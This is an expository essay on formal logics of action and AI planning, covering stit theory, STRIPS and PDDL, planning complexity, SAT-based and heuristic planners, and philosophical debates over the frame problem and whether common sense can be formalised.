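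Without the timer, the robot sees to it that φ on h₂. On h₃ the lamp goes off but the robot doesn't see to it, since its choice also allowed h₄. On h₁, both agents see to it that φ, although either button would have been enough. The deliberative condition requires that the result wasn't already settled before anyone chose. It doesn't require that the result depended on one agent's choice, given what the other agent did. I think this is the better test for responsibility, because if we excused anyone whose press made no difference, nobody would be responsible on h₁.

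Stit theory can also describe what an agent failed to do. If ◇φ means that φ is true on some history through the present moment, then ◇(the robot sees to it that the lamp is off) means that the robot could have turned off the lamp. This is true on h₄, where the robot waited. Refraining means seeing to it that one doesn't see to something, so refraining from refraining is the same as doing.

### Ability and other people

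The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ordinary modal logic can't express ability. Someone drawing a card from a pack can draw one that is red or black, but has neither the ability to draw a red one nor the ability to draw a black one. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once also lacks the ability to hit it. The formula ⟨draw⟩red is too weak to express ability because it is true whenever a red card might come up. In branching time, drawing is a single choice that contains some histories where the card is red and others where it is black. The agent can therefore see to it that the card is red or black, but can't see to it that the card is a particular colour. Likewise, the choice that contains the lucky dart throw also contains misses.

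Stit theory assumes that agents choose independently, so every combination of their choices is possible. Oddly, this implies that nobody can make anyone else do anything that wasn't already settled. Suppose the person's choice guaranteed that the robot sees to it that φ (in Chellas's sense). The person's choice overlaps with each of the robot's choices, so each of those would have to guarantee φ, and φ would be true on every history. Herzig and colleagues point out that independence is plausible for trying but less so for succeeding. Two people can both decide to go through a narrow door, but they can't both get through at once. The related logics of "bringing it about that" drop the assumption, so they can describe one agent getting another to act.

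### What an agent ought to do

The separation between agents and events matters for obligations. Suppose the robot can leave a parcel where it is, which is acceptable, or take a shortcut that will either deliver it early or break it, depending on luck. The best history is the one with early delivery, so it ought to be that the robot takes the shortcut, but it doesn't follow that the robot ought to take it. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) used stit theory to formulate the assumption that these two "oughts" coincide, and showed that it is mistaken. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) adds the agent's beliefs, because an agent that doesn't know how to fulfil an obligation should be excused for failing to.

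In dynamic logic, an action is forbidden if every way of doing it leads to a violation. Requiring an action is harder to express, because the violation must follow from *not* doing it, and logicians disagree about what counts as the complement of an action.

### Putting the action back

Stit theory can't express a plan. "The robot sees to it that the parcel is in B" doesn't specify how the parcel gets there or in what order the robot acts. Belnap and Perloff left actions out on purpose, as they explain in *In the realm of agents*. Propositional dynamic logic can express what would happen after PickUp; Go(A, B), but not that the robot actually does it, and Segerberg notes that "sees to it that" can't be defined in it. An arrow in its models shows only that a transition is possible, not whether an agent controls it.

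Several systems combine the two. Segerberg introduced programs of the form "bring about φ", which make it possible to describe an agent bringing about one thing *by* bringing about another. In the Dynamic Logic of Agency, which Herzig and Lorini published in 2010, Happ(i:α)φ means that agent i now performs α and φ is true afterwards. Putting ◇ in front turns it into a statement about what could have happened. On h₄, where nobody touched the lamp, we can then write

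◇Happ(robot:Press)¬LampOn

This names the action the robot could have performed, which the stit formula left out. The original system covered only single actions. A later extension, Ockhamist propositional dynamic logic, adds sequences, choices, tests and loops, so the missed opportunity can also be a whole plan.

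## How do working planners use descriptions of action?

Most working planners use much less logic than the formalisms described so far. They descend from STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970 for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. STRIPS used a theorem prover to answer questions about a single state, but it worked out the effects of actions by editing a list of facts.

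### Taking change out of the logic

In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) found two faults in Green's planner. It combined the search for a course of action with the search for proofs about individual states, which was grossly inefficient. It also needed frame axioms, which lengthened its proofs. Nilsson and Fikes therefore designed the STRIPS planner to update states outside the logic, using an "extra-logical mechanism".

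A STRIPS operator describes an action with a precondition, an add list and a delete list. To apply it, the program proves the precondition from the formulas that describe the current state, removes the formulas on the delete list, adds those on the add list, and keeps everything else. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) use the name "STRIPS assumption" for the idea that an operator affects only what its two lists mention.

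In practice, this removes the frame problem. Nobody has to list the facts an action doesn't change, and the program does no reasoning to carry them forward. STRIPS kept all formulas in one shared store and recorded only how each state differed from the initial one, so it didn't have to copy the unchanged facts.

STRIPS chooses operators by means-ends analysis, a strategy taken from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. It first tries to prove the goal in the current state. If it can't, it looks for an operator whose add list would let the unfinished proof continue, and makes that operator's precondition the next subgoal. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, report that the program easily found a four-step plan for gathering three boxes, a problem that Green's planner had been unable to solve. It solved three larger tasks, in a model of a corridor with four rooms, in one to about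 two minutes each, and applied only operators that appeared in the final plan. The plans weren't always sensible. To reach a high light switch, one plan had the robot climb onto a box, climb off, push the box to the switch, and climb back on.

STRIPS loses the ability to reason about actions themselves. As Brachman and Levesque point out, it represents one state at a time and keeps no history, and its operators aren't part of the description of the world. It therefore can't work out what must have happened for the parcel to be in B, or prove that no sequence of actions could put the parcel in both rooms. It also assumes that only one action happens at a time, that actions are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing else changes the world.

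### When editing a list goes wrong

Updating by lists can also produce false conclusions. Suppose the robot is in A, and someone adds the true sentence ¬RobotAt(B) to the description. Going from A to B deletes RobotAt(A) and adds RobotAt(B) but leaves ¬RobotAt(B) in place, so the description contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover can prove that the lamp is on, and STRIPS could offer a walk to B as a plan for turning on the lamp. We could extend the delete list to cover this sentence, but another true sentence, such as "the robot and the parcel are in the same room", might cause the same problem.

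In *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), McCarthy credits Lifschitz with noticing this instability and calls it a defect of any system that updates its descriptions other than by deduction. In 1987 Lifschitz published conditions that prevent it. Facts that can change must be atomic, which means simple statements like RobotAt(A) without "not", "or" or quantifiers. More complex formulas may appear only if they are true in every state. The operators must also be accurate. Whenever an operator's precondition holds, the action must be possible, everything on the add list must be true afterwards, and any atomic fact that was true before and isn't on the delete list must still be true.

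Under these conditions, if STRIPS accepts a plan, the robot can carry it out, and every formula in the final description will be true. The proof is by induction, since each action leads from one accurate description to another.

McCarthy also put the update rule back into logic, as a single axiom. If the precondition of action a holds in s, then

db(p, result(a, s)) ↔ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s)) ∨ add(p, a, s)

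where db(p, s) means that formula p is in the database for situation s. This has the same form as the successor state axioms that Reiter published six years later. But it only determines which formulas are in the database, and it takes something like Lifschitz's conditions to guarantee that those formulas are true.

### The robot in eight actions

If we use only atomic facts, we can describe a state completely by listing what is true and treating everything else as false. A plain STRIPS operator has the same effects in every state, so we need to change the robot's table of actions to fit this format. We split Toggle into two actions, TurnOn and TurnOff. The Go actions are harder, since they move the parcel only if the robot is holding it. To handle this, we treat a held parcel as being in no room.

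| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go(A, B) | RobotAt(A) | RobotAt(B) | RobotAt(A) |
| Go(B, A) | RobotAt(B) | RobotAt(A) | RobotAt(B) |
| PickUp(A) | RobotAt(A), ParcelAt(A) | Holding | ParcelAt(A) |
| PickUp(B) | RobotAt(B), ParcelAt(B) | Holding | ParcelAt(B) |
| Drop(A) | RobotAt(A), Holding | ParcelAt(A) | Holding |
| Drop(B) | RobotAt(B), Holding | ParcelAt(B) | Holding |
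| TurnOn | None | LampOn | None |
| TurnOff | None | None | LampOn |

Carrying the parcel to B now changes only the robot's location. The parcel is in no room before or after the trip, so there is no indirect effect. PickUp no longer needs an empty gripper as a precondition, because if the parcel is in a room, the robot isn't holding it.

There are still 12 possible states, with two places for the robot, three for the parcel (A, B or the gripper) and two settings for the lamp. But ParcelAt(B) now means that the parcel is in B and the robot is not holding it. The earlier plan of picking up the parcel, going to B and switching on the lamp no longer achieves ParcelAt(B), because the robot must also drop the parcel. This encoding avoids the ramification problem without solving it, since someone had to notice the dependence and choose fluents that remove it.

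Planners today usually read such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998. In PDDL, one schema covers both pick-up actions:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (parcel-at ?r))
  :effect (and (holding) (not (parcel-at ?r))))
```

Here ?r is a variable for a room, and the negated fact in the effect serves as the delete list. The schemas go into a domain file. A separate problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain can be used for many problems.

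Later versions of PDDL added numbers, actions that take time, and rules that derive some facts from others. For example, a rule can derive a letter's location from the location of the parcel that contains it, and the planner recomputes the letter's location in each state. Such rules handle many indirect effects, but only for facts that no action changes directly.

### How hard is it to find a plan?

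A problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. Suppose a robot faces a row of lamps and can turn on a lamp only if every lamp to its left is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The row works like a binary counter. Getting from all off to all on takes 7 steps with three lamps and 2ⁿ − 1 with n lamps. With a hundred lamps, a hundred operators describe everything the robot can do, but the shortest plan has about 10³⁰ steps.

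Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete if the description has no variables, as in the robot's table. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class.

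A program can establish that a plan exists within this memory limit even when the plan itself would be too long to store. To find out whether one state can lead to another in N steps, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, continuing to halve until it reaches single steps. With n fluents, a plan never needs more than 2ⁿ steps, so n halvings are enough and the program only has to remember about n states at once, although it may run for an extremely long time. Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating the transitions of a Turing machine with limited memory into STRIPS operators, so that finding a plan amounts to running the machine.

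The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, all positive, and two effects. For actions with one precondition and one effect, nobody knew the exact complexity as of February 2026. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) investigated how long the shortest plan can be in such problems. The worst case is 29 actions with five fluents and 39 with six, where visiting all 64 states would take 63. For seven fluents, they found a case that needs 50 actions but couldn't rule out longer ones. These results are evidence, but not proof, that the plans stay fairly short, which would make the problem NP-complete.

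NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. As Kautz and Selman (1996) explain, planning is NP-complete if we only want plans of polynomial length, because a program can then check a proposed plan quickly. This limit excludes the row of a hundred lamps, but a plan with 10³⁰ steps would have little practical use.

Bylander found the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", which means planning from any description without special advice about the subject. I think this was too gloomy, because the results are about the worst case and programs have since solved many large problems that don't resemble it.

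### Plans as solutions to a formula

Kautz and Selman thought that planning researchers had learned the wrong lesson from the failure of Green's planner on larger problems. They blamed first-order theorem proving, not general-purpose reasoning. By the 1990s, there were fast programs for propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding truth values that make a given formula true. Kautz and Selman turned planning into a SAT problem.

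They fix the number of steps in advance and use a separate variable for each fluent and each action at each time. For the robot and a limit of five steps, that makes 36 variables for the fluents and 40 for the actions. If the solver finds suitable truth values, the plan consists of the actions whose variables are true. Kautz, McAllester and Selman, in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, describe what the formula has to contain:

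- The initial state holds at time 0, and the goal holds at the end.
- An action at time t implies its preconditions at t and its effects at t + 1.
- Only one action happens at a time.
- Fluents don't change without an action that changes them.

The last line brings back the frame axioms. Without them, a SAT solver finds plans that don't work, because it can make LampOn true at the last moment without any action. In Green's prover, a missing frame axiom had a different effect, causing it to miss plans that would have worked.

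The eight actions and six fluents make 48 pairs, and in 34 of them the action never affects the fluent. Frame axioms in McCarthy and Hayes's style therefore take 68 clauses for each step. Explanation closure takes only 12, two for each fluent. For example, this clause covers the robot's grip:

Holding₀ ∧ ¬Holding₁ → Drop(A)₀ ∨ Drop(B)₀

Explanation closure also allows actions to share a step if they don't interfere with each other. For instance, the robot can pick up the parcel and turn on the lamp in the same step. The older frame axioms would make this contradictory, because under one of them, picking up the parcel leaves the lamp as it was.

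If we don't know how many steps to allow, we can double the limit until the solver succeeds, then search between the last two limits for the shortest plan. If the shortest plan has five steps, we would try limits of 2, 4, 8, 6 and 5.

Kautz and Selman solved planning problems with Walksat, a solver that starts from random truth values and keeps changing them to satisfy more of the formula. On one block-stacking problem, Walksat took 22 seconds, while Graphplan, a leading planner of the time, took over seven hours. Walksat also found an optimal 36-step plan for a problem with 19 blocks, which Graphplan hadn't solved after ten hours. A different solver proved that the plan for the smaller problem was as short as possible, although it couldn't find a plan itself.

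The comparison favours Walksat somewhat, because Kautz and Selman wrote these formulas by hand. When they generated formulas automatically from Graphplan's data, the formulas for the two block problems were too large for their solvers. *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning* presents their later system, Blackbox, which translated STRIPS problems directly and outperformed both earlier planners on some hard benchmarks. Answer set programs find plans in a similar way, but use the frame default instead of explanation closure.

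### Ignoring what actions delete

Other planners search through states as STRIPS did, but they estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. They often get this estimate by solving an easier problem, called the delete relaxation, in which the actions have no delete lists. Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel used it in their planner FF in 2001. STRIPS had already taken a similar shortcut by ignoring delete lists when it looked for relevant operators, as Fikes and Nilsson note.

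Without delete lists, actions can only add facts, so no action can undo another's effects and none needs to be performed twice. Bylander showed that, when all preconditions are positive, a program can decide in polynomial time whether such a problem has a plan, but that finding the shortest plan is NP-complete. FF therefore uses a relaxed plan that it can find quickly, even if it isn't the shortest.

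Suppose the robot starts in A with the parcel on the floor beside it and the lamp off. The goal is to have the parcel in B, the lamp on and the robot back in A. A shortest real plan has five steps: PickUp(A), Go(A, B), Drop(B), Go(B, A), TurnOn. To find a relaxed plan, the planner applies every possible action in rounds until all the goal facts appear.

| Round | New facts | Actions that add them |
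|---|---|---|
| Start | RobotAt(A), ParcelAt(A) | None |
| 1 | Holding, RobotAt(B), LampOn | PickUp(A), Go(A, B), TurnOn |
| 2 | ParcelAt(B) | Drop(B) |

It then works backwards from the goal to find the actions it needs. ParcelAt(B) needs Drop(B), which needs Holding and RobotAt(B), and those need PickUp(A) and Go(A, B). LampOn needs TurnOn. RobotAt(A) was true at the start and nothing has deleted it, so it needs no action. The relaxed plan has four steps because the robot is in both rooms at once and doesn't have to return to A.

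The planner makes the same estimate for each state it could reach next.

| First action | Relaxed steps remaining | Real steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| PickUp(A) | 3 | 4 |
| TurnOn | 3 | 4 |
| Go(A, B) | 4 | 6 |

The estimates are too low, but they correctly favour picking up the parcel or turning on the lamp over leaving without the parcel. After the robot has done both, the estimate is 2. It is still 2 after the robot goes to B, because the estimate then includes the trip home. A planner that accepted only immediate improvements would get stuck at A. FF searches further ahead in such cases and finds that Go(A, B) followed by Drop(B) lowers the estimate to 1.

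If all preconditions are positive, the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, because any real plan also works when nothing is deleted. The relaxed plan can be much shorter, though. For example, if every trip used up some of the robot's battery, the battery would never run out in the relaxed problem, so the estimate wouldn't account for the possibility that it might in the real one.

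### Competitions and plan validators

McDermott and colleagues created PDDL for the first International Planning Competition in 1998, so that different planners could work on the same problems. The competition has run every few years since. Some of its tracks require an optimal plan, while others accept any valid plan and reward speed or quality. A good result is evidence of how a planner performs on that competition's domains, but the best planner for one domain can do badly in another.

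The organisers check the plans with a plan validator such as VAL. It starts with the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's precondition and updating the facts. At the end it checks the goal. The four-step relaxed plan for the robot fails the goal check. The robot can carry out PickUp(A), Go(A, B), Drop(B) and TurnOn, but it finishes in B. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the length of the plan, even if finding the plan took hours.

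A validator can contain mistakes, so researchers have also used computers to check the theory behind it. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, contains a machine-checked proof of Lifschitz's soundness theorem for operators with atomic effects and applies the theorem to PDDL. The proof shows that if a plan is executable under the formal rules, performing its actions leads to a state that matches the final description. The same Isabelle project includes a validator that uses these rules.

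### Carrying out the plan

A valid plan can still go wrong on a real robot. Shakey often ended up in a different state from the one STRIPS had predicted, so Fikes and Nilsson added a program that monitored its progress. For each point in the plan, it used regression to compute a kernel, which is the set of facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. These are the kernels for the five-step plan:

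| Kernel | Next action |
|---|---|
| RobotAt(A), ParcelAt(A) | PickUp(A) |
| RobotAt(A), Holding | Go(A, B) |
| RobotAt(B), Holding | Drop(B) |
| RobotAt(B), ParcelAt(B) | Go(B, A) |
| RobotAt(A), ParcelAt(B) | TurnOn |
| RobotAt(A), ParcelAt(B), LampOn | None; the goal is reached |

After each action, the monitor reads the table from the bottom up and continues from the first kernel that is true. If the parcel slips out of the gripper during PickUp(A), the robot tries again. If a person takes the parcel to B while the robot is still in A, the robot skips to turning on the lamp. If the robot arrives in B but has left the parcel in A, no kernel is true, so it needs a new plan. The monitor assumes that the robot's sensor readings are correct, however, so a false reading can make it repeat a step or abandon a good plan.

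Robots can now use PDDL planners through PlanSys2, an open-source package for the Robot Operating System that finds plans and manages their execution. Outside robotics, the company Core Security connected a PDDL planner to its penetration-testing software around 2010. In penetration testing, security experts attack a client's network to find its weaknesses. An action might be an exploit whose preconditions are a particular operating system and a connection to the target, and whose effect is control of another computer that can be used to launch the next attack.

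## Is the frame problem solved, and can common sense be formalised?

Anyone writing a planning task in PDDL can ignore the frame problem, because the planner leaves every fact unchanged unless an action's effects list it. Logicians also have several solutions. Philosophers use the name for a wider problem than the one McCarthy and Hayes described. Since the late 1970s they have argued that it is a deep puzzle about the mind, and some doubt that any computer program could solve it.

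### The technical problem

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, Shanahan judges the technical version "more-or-less solved" and cites Lifschitz's history of the frame default in support. A solution must describe what actions change without a long list of formulas about what they leave unchanged. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects.

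Some of these cases, such as the soup bowl and the meshed gears, remain awkward. Researchers have found ways around most of the difficulties, but these usually require more work from whoever writes the axioms.

Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that Reiter's method avoids frame axioms only by using "hugely and implausibly bold" axioms, which assume, for example, that whoever writes them knows every possible cause of a given change. That is a fair complaint about a theory of a real kitchen, but it matters much less for a planning task deliberately kept small. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that the solutions "have all failed in at least one respect". Gryz also asks why there are no thinking machines if the problem that held them back is solved. This argument is weak, because a machine could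 have a perfect solution to the frame problem and still lack almost everything else it needs to think.

### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the wider problem with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but failed to work out that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

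The designers then build R1D1, which considers all the implications of its actions. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started another useless proof, when the bomb explodes. They decide to teach the next robot, R2D1, to ignore irrelevant implications. Its bomb also explodes while it sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of implications that it has found to be irrelevant.

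The technical work addresses the first two failures fairly well. R1 lacked a solution to the ramification problem, and a causal rule that things on a wagon move with it would have saved the battery. R1D1 needed what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which STRIPS already used, of changing the facts that an action affects without examining the rest.

R2D1's difficulty is harder to remove, because what is relevant depends on the circumstances in ways nobody could list completely in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. Gryz points out that even the temperature outside the bomb room can be relevant, because at −100°C the cold would freeze the bomb and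 R1's original plan would have been safe.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, turned this into an argument against explaining the mind as a computer. He compared working out the consequences of an action to testing a scientific theory, where anything we know might matter. The computational theory of mind he had in mind explains thinking as a series of mechanical operations on sentence-like representations, each responding only to their form. But a sentence's form doesn't show whether it is relevant, because that depends on everything else the thinker believes. A machine that thinks this way therefore faces what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". If it examines all its beliefs, it takes too long, and if it examines only some, it needs a principled way of choosing them.

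Fodor wanted an explanation of how a thinker comes to realise that bananas and mandolins bear on a problem at all. A program that has access to everything and is still fast does not provide one. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to type in the two words first.

A better reply is that people don't meet Fodor's standard either. A novice chess player has all the information needed to foresee losing a queen, and loses it anyway. A machine could use rules of thumb to limit its reasoning and sometimes miss things, as we do. Fodor answered that this leaves open how to set the limit. That is true, but we no longer need a method that guarantees the machine has revised every belief it should. We only need to explain how people get it right as often as they do.

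Fodor argued that everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, that it therefore depends on all of the thinker's beliefs, and that no machine of the usual kind could do it. White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, disputes the second step. White concedes that the mainstream nonmonotonic solutions to the frame problem are probably open to Fodor's criticism, but argues that McCain and Turner's causal theories, suitably reformulated, are not. If so, Fodor was wrong to infer that nonmonotonic reasoning must always depend on all of the thinker's beliefs. However, a well-behaved proof system doesn't determine which few of a machine's millions of facts to use as premises, which is the question Bar-Hillel had put to McCarthy in 1958.

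### Fridgeons

Solutions to the frame problem seem to rely on inertia, the observation that most things don't change when someone acts. Fodor had a separate objection to this. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, since none is a fridgeon any more. So whether most things stay the same depends on which properties we count.

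Shanahan's answer was that fridgeons are easy to formalise. We need only one rule:

Holds(Fridgeon(x), s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ Holds(FridgeOn, s)

When someone switches off the fridge, FridgeOn becomes false, and the rule then implies that no particle is a fridgeon. Explanation closure works equally well. It stays short as long as few actions affect any one fluent, and only actions that affect the fridge can affect whether a particle is a fridgeon, even though one such action changes an astronomical number of fluents. Gryz adds that we don't need invented properties to make Fodor's point, because the locations of elementary particles change even more often, and we ignore those too.

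Properties like Nelson Goodman's "grue" cause trouble for inertia. Something is grue if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. Similarly, the robot's lamp is "noonlit" if it is on before noon, or off at noon or later. If the lamp is on just before noon and nobody touches it, applying inertia to both fluents gives conflicting predictions, since the lamp must stay on to remain "on" but go off at noon to remain "noonlit".

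| | Just before noon | Noon, if the lamp stays on | Noon, if the lamp goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LampOn | True | True | False |
| Noonlit | True | False | True |
| Fluent that breaks inertia | | Noonlit | LampOn |

Each outcome breaks inertia once, so a default theory allows both, including the one in which the lamp goes off by itself and stays noonlit. Fridgeons don't cause this problem, because an action forces the fridge to change, and the particles' status as fridgeons changes with it. At noon no action forces a change, so the theory has no basis for preferring one inertia assumption to the other.

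Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this one of the few points made by philosophers that raise a genuine difficulty for formalisation, but considers it peripheral. People who formalise a domain choose a small set of fluents and don't have to admit every definable property. They should choose predicates that are projectable, Goodman's term for predicates whose past instances are a good guide to new cases. Thomason doesn't know of any systematic account in the AI literature of how to do this, so the theory still relies on its author's good sense.

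### A quarrel about a name

All this often irritated AI researchers. Patrick Hayes, who had helped to name the frame problem, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Thomason makes a more specific complaint, using an example. If you put $20 in your wallet and go to the store, you can assume that the money will still be in the wallet, but you can't assume that it will stay on the store's counter if you leave it there while you shop, because of what you know about shops and people. Thomason objects that including all such knowledge in the frame problem makes it the same as the problem of formalising common sense, and neglects the new logical problems that AI discovered.

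This is right about the name, but renaming the larger problem doesn't solve it. Lormand thinks a computational account of human thought still has to meet the philosophers' objections somehow, though he considers them only superficially related to the original problem.

### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought researchers had created the frame problem by trying to represent the world as a collection of separate facts. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described human life as skilled bodily activity in a familiar world. On this view, people mostly know how to act without looking up facts and inferring what to do, so they don't have to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

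Dreyfus argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress. If a programmer specifies which facts matter in each context, the machine still has to recognise the context. To do that, it must pick out the relevant features of its surroundings, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. For example, we recognise two dots in a picture as eyes only because we have already seen the whole as a face. Dreyfus thought AI's successes gave little reason to expect the regress to stop, because they came from chess and other small domains in which someone had fixed the relevant facts beforehand.

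Physics World quotes Dreyfus's claim that AI based on Heidegger's principles explains why the frame problem never arises, rather than ignoring or solving it. Nobody has built much on this basis. Rodney Brooks made robots that react to their surroundings without an internal description of them, but even Dreyfus objected that they responded only to fixed features and so "finesse rather than solve" the problem. Dreyfus preferred Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns that brain activity settles into. Shanahan points out that Dreyfus never explained how people work out what is relevant when their familiar skills are not enough.

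### McDermott changes sides

Hayes's "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978) proposed writing down everything ordinary people know about the physical world in one large theory, organised in clusters of closely connected concepts. "The Naive Physics Perplex" (Davis, 1998) contrasts this plan with the microworlds that most researchers later worked on, each covering a small range of phenomena.

Reichgelt (1987) lists Drew McDermott, with Hayes, McCarthy and Moore, among those who held that researchers could express what people know in logic before deciding how a program would use it. In "A critique of pure reason" (1987), McDermott gave up this view. If no program uses a set of axioms, we can judge the axioms only by what follows from them. Their deductive consequences are of interest only if much of thinking is deduction, and McDermott had come to believe that very little of it is. We guess at a cause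 when we find an empty soda cup and infer how it got there, and we make plans without proving that they will work. Nonmonotonic logic was supposed to cover such cases, but McDermott's own work on the Yale shooting problem had shown how easily it gave the wrong answer. McDermott regretted that this left researchers to write programs without a logical theory to guide them.

The journal published the paper with replies, and other replies circulated as drafts. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, McCarthy conceded that finding a suitable model of a situation takes more than deduction, but argued that within the model we do something very like proving that a plan will work. For example, to measure a building's height by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall, we need common sense to choose the formula for falling bodies, and the rest is calculation. He also predicted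 that anyone who invented a rival notation for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note in McCarthy's files, discusses which inferences deduction can usefully perform, whether or not people perform them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. It took long foundational work to make this a deduction, and according to the note, common-sense physics is likely to take similar effort. This is a good answer to the claim that people rarely deduce, but it gives no reason to expect that the work will succeed for common-sense physics as it did for geometry.

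Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott but tried to save part of the programme. Most conclusions that follow from our beliefs are not worth drawing, and which ones are depends on what we want. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore reason very differently, one intelligently and the other stupidly. Doyle concluded that reasoning is an activity, and that a theory of it has to cover preferences and plans as well as beliefs. But researchers could still specify all of these before programming.

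Others thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has good reasons to think there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe them. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credited the logicians with drawing attention to the content of knowledge, but objected to their account of what it means to know something. A contradictory set of beliefs has no model and implies everything. By that account, one hidden contradiction would make all of a person's knowledge meaningless, yet people with conflicting beliefs function perfectly well.

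### Cracking an egg

Ernest Davis proposed cracking an egg as a test of whether logic could formalise common sense. A cook cracks a raw egg against a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart and lets the contents fall into the bowl. A theory should explain why this works and predict what happens if the cook strikes very slowly, lays the egg in the bowl and presses on it, or tries to peel a raw egg like a boiled one. It should also predict what happens if the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of paper or soft clay, or if the cook tries the same procedure with a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M.

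Each variant adds a detail that recipes never include, such as the stiffness of the bowl, so the test is partly about relevance. It is much larger than the Yale shooting problem but still covers only a few seconds of activity in a kitchen.

Shanahan, Lifschitz and Morgenstern each published a solution to Davis's egg-cracking problem. All three treated it as a planning problem and used the situation calculus or the event calculus, with separate groups of axioms for matters such as geometry and materials. Each proved that the normal procedure gets the egg into the bowl. According to Thomason, they wrote the axioms with variants in mind and considered some of them, but none covered Davis's whole list of variants. It is unclear whether anyone ran the axioms on a computer.

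The results show that experts can formalise a modest piece of common sense, but only with a lot of work. Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, complained that most researchers preferred to invent new logics and study their properties. The three solutions give little idea of how much more work it would take to formalise a whole kitchen, let alone everything else a cook knows.

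### Elaboration tolerance

Davis's variants also test what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, which is how easily we can change a description to take account of new facts or circumstances. Ideally, we only have to add a sentence. English is very tolerant, since adding "the bowl is made of paper" is enough to change what a reader expects. McCarthy's test case was the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, where a new fact might be that there is also a bridge.

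The robot's descriptions vary a good deal in this respect. If the rule for PickUp is a default, we can allow for the glued parcel by adding a sentence, whereas an ordinary formula would have to be rewritten. The version with eight STRIPS actions is intolerant in another way, because it treats a held parcel as being in no room. If we later need to know which room the robot has carried the parcel into, we have to redesign most of the actions.

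Researchers also want formalisations to be reusable. Davis found that much of the knowledge in a theory of carrying things in boxes also applies to boxes with lids, boxes with small holes, and trays. For the egg problem, Morgenstern suggested judging a formalisation by its elaboration tolerance, its reusability, and how well it matches human intuition and the real world. Thomason considers the matches with intuition and the real world too subjective as criteria, and would rather generate new scenarios automatically and test the axioms on them.

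Scale is another obstacle. The Cyc project, which began in Texas in 1984, planned to enter about 100 million pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand. According to Gryz, it had entered just over a million after six years, with up to 30 people typing at a time. Thomason suspects that human expertise might not be enough for such a task even with ample funding, and reports that work on formalising common sense has been slow since 2010.

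### Do language models solve the relevance problem?

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, without being given rules about what is relevant. An operation called attention computes how much each part of the text should influence the processing of each other part. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) acknowledges that this seems to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus described, because a model can focus on relevant features without a regress of rules about context. But it objects on Heidegger's behalf that the model only calculates relevance, as closeness between lists of numbers, and that nothing matters to the model. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument, and attributes models' false statements to their lack of any involvement in the world.

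These papers have moved some way from Dreyfus's position. He predicted that machines that represented the world as separate facts would fail in open-ended situations. If a machine does pick out what is relevant, the objection that it doesn't care about what it picks out concerns how to interpret its success, and no test of its answers could settle this.

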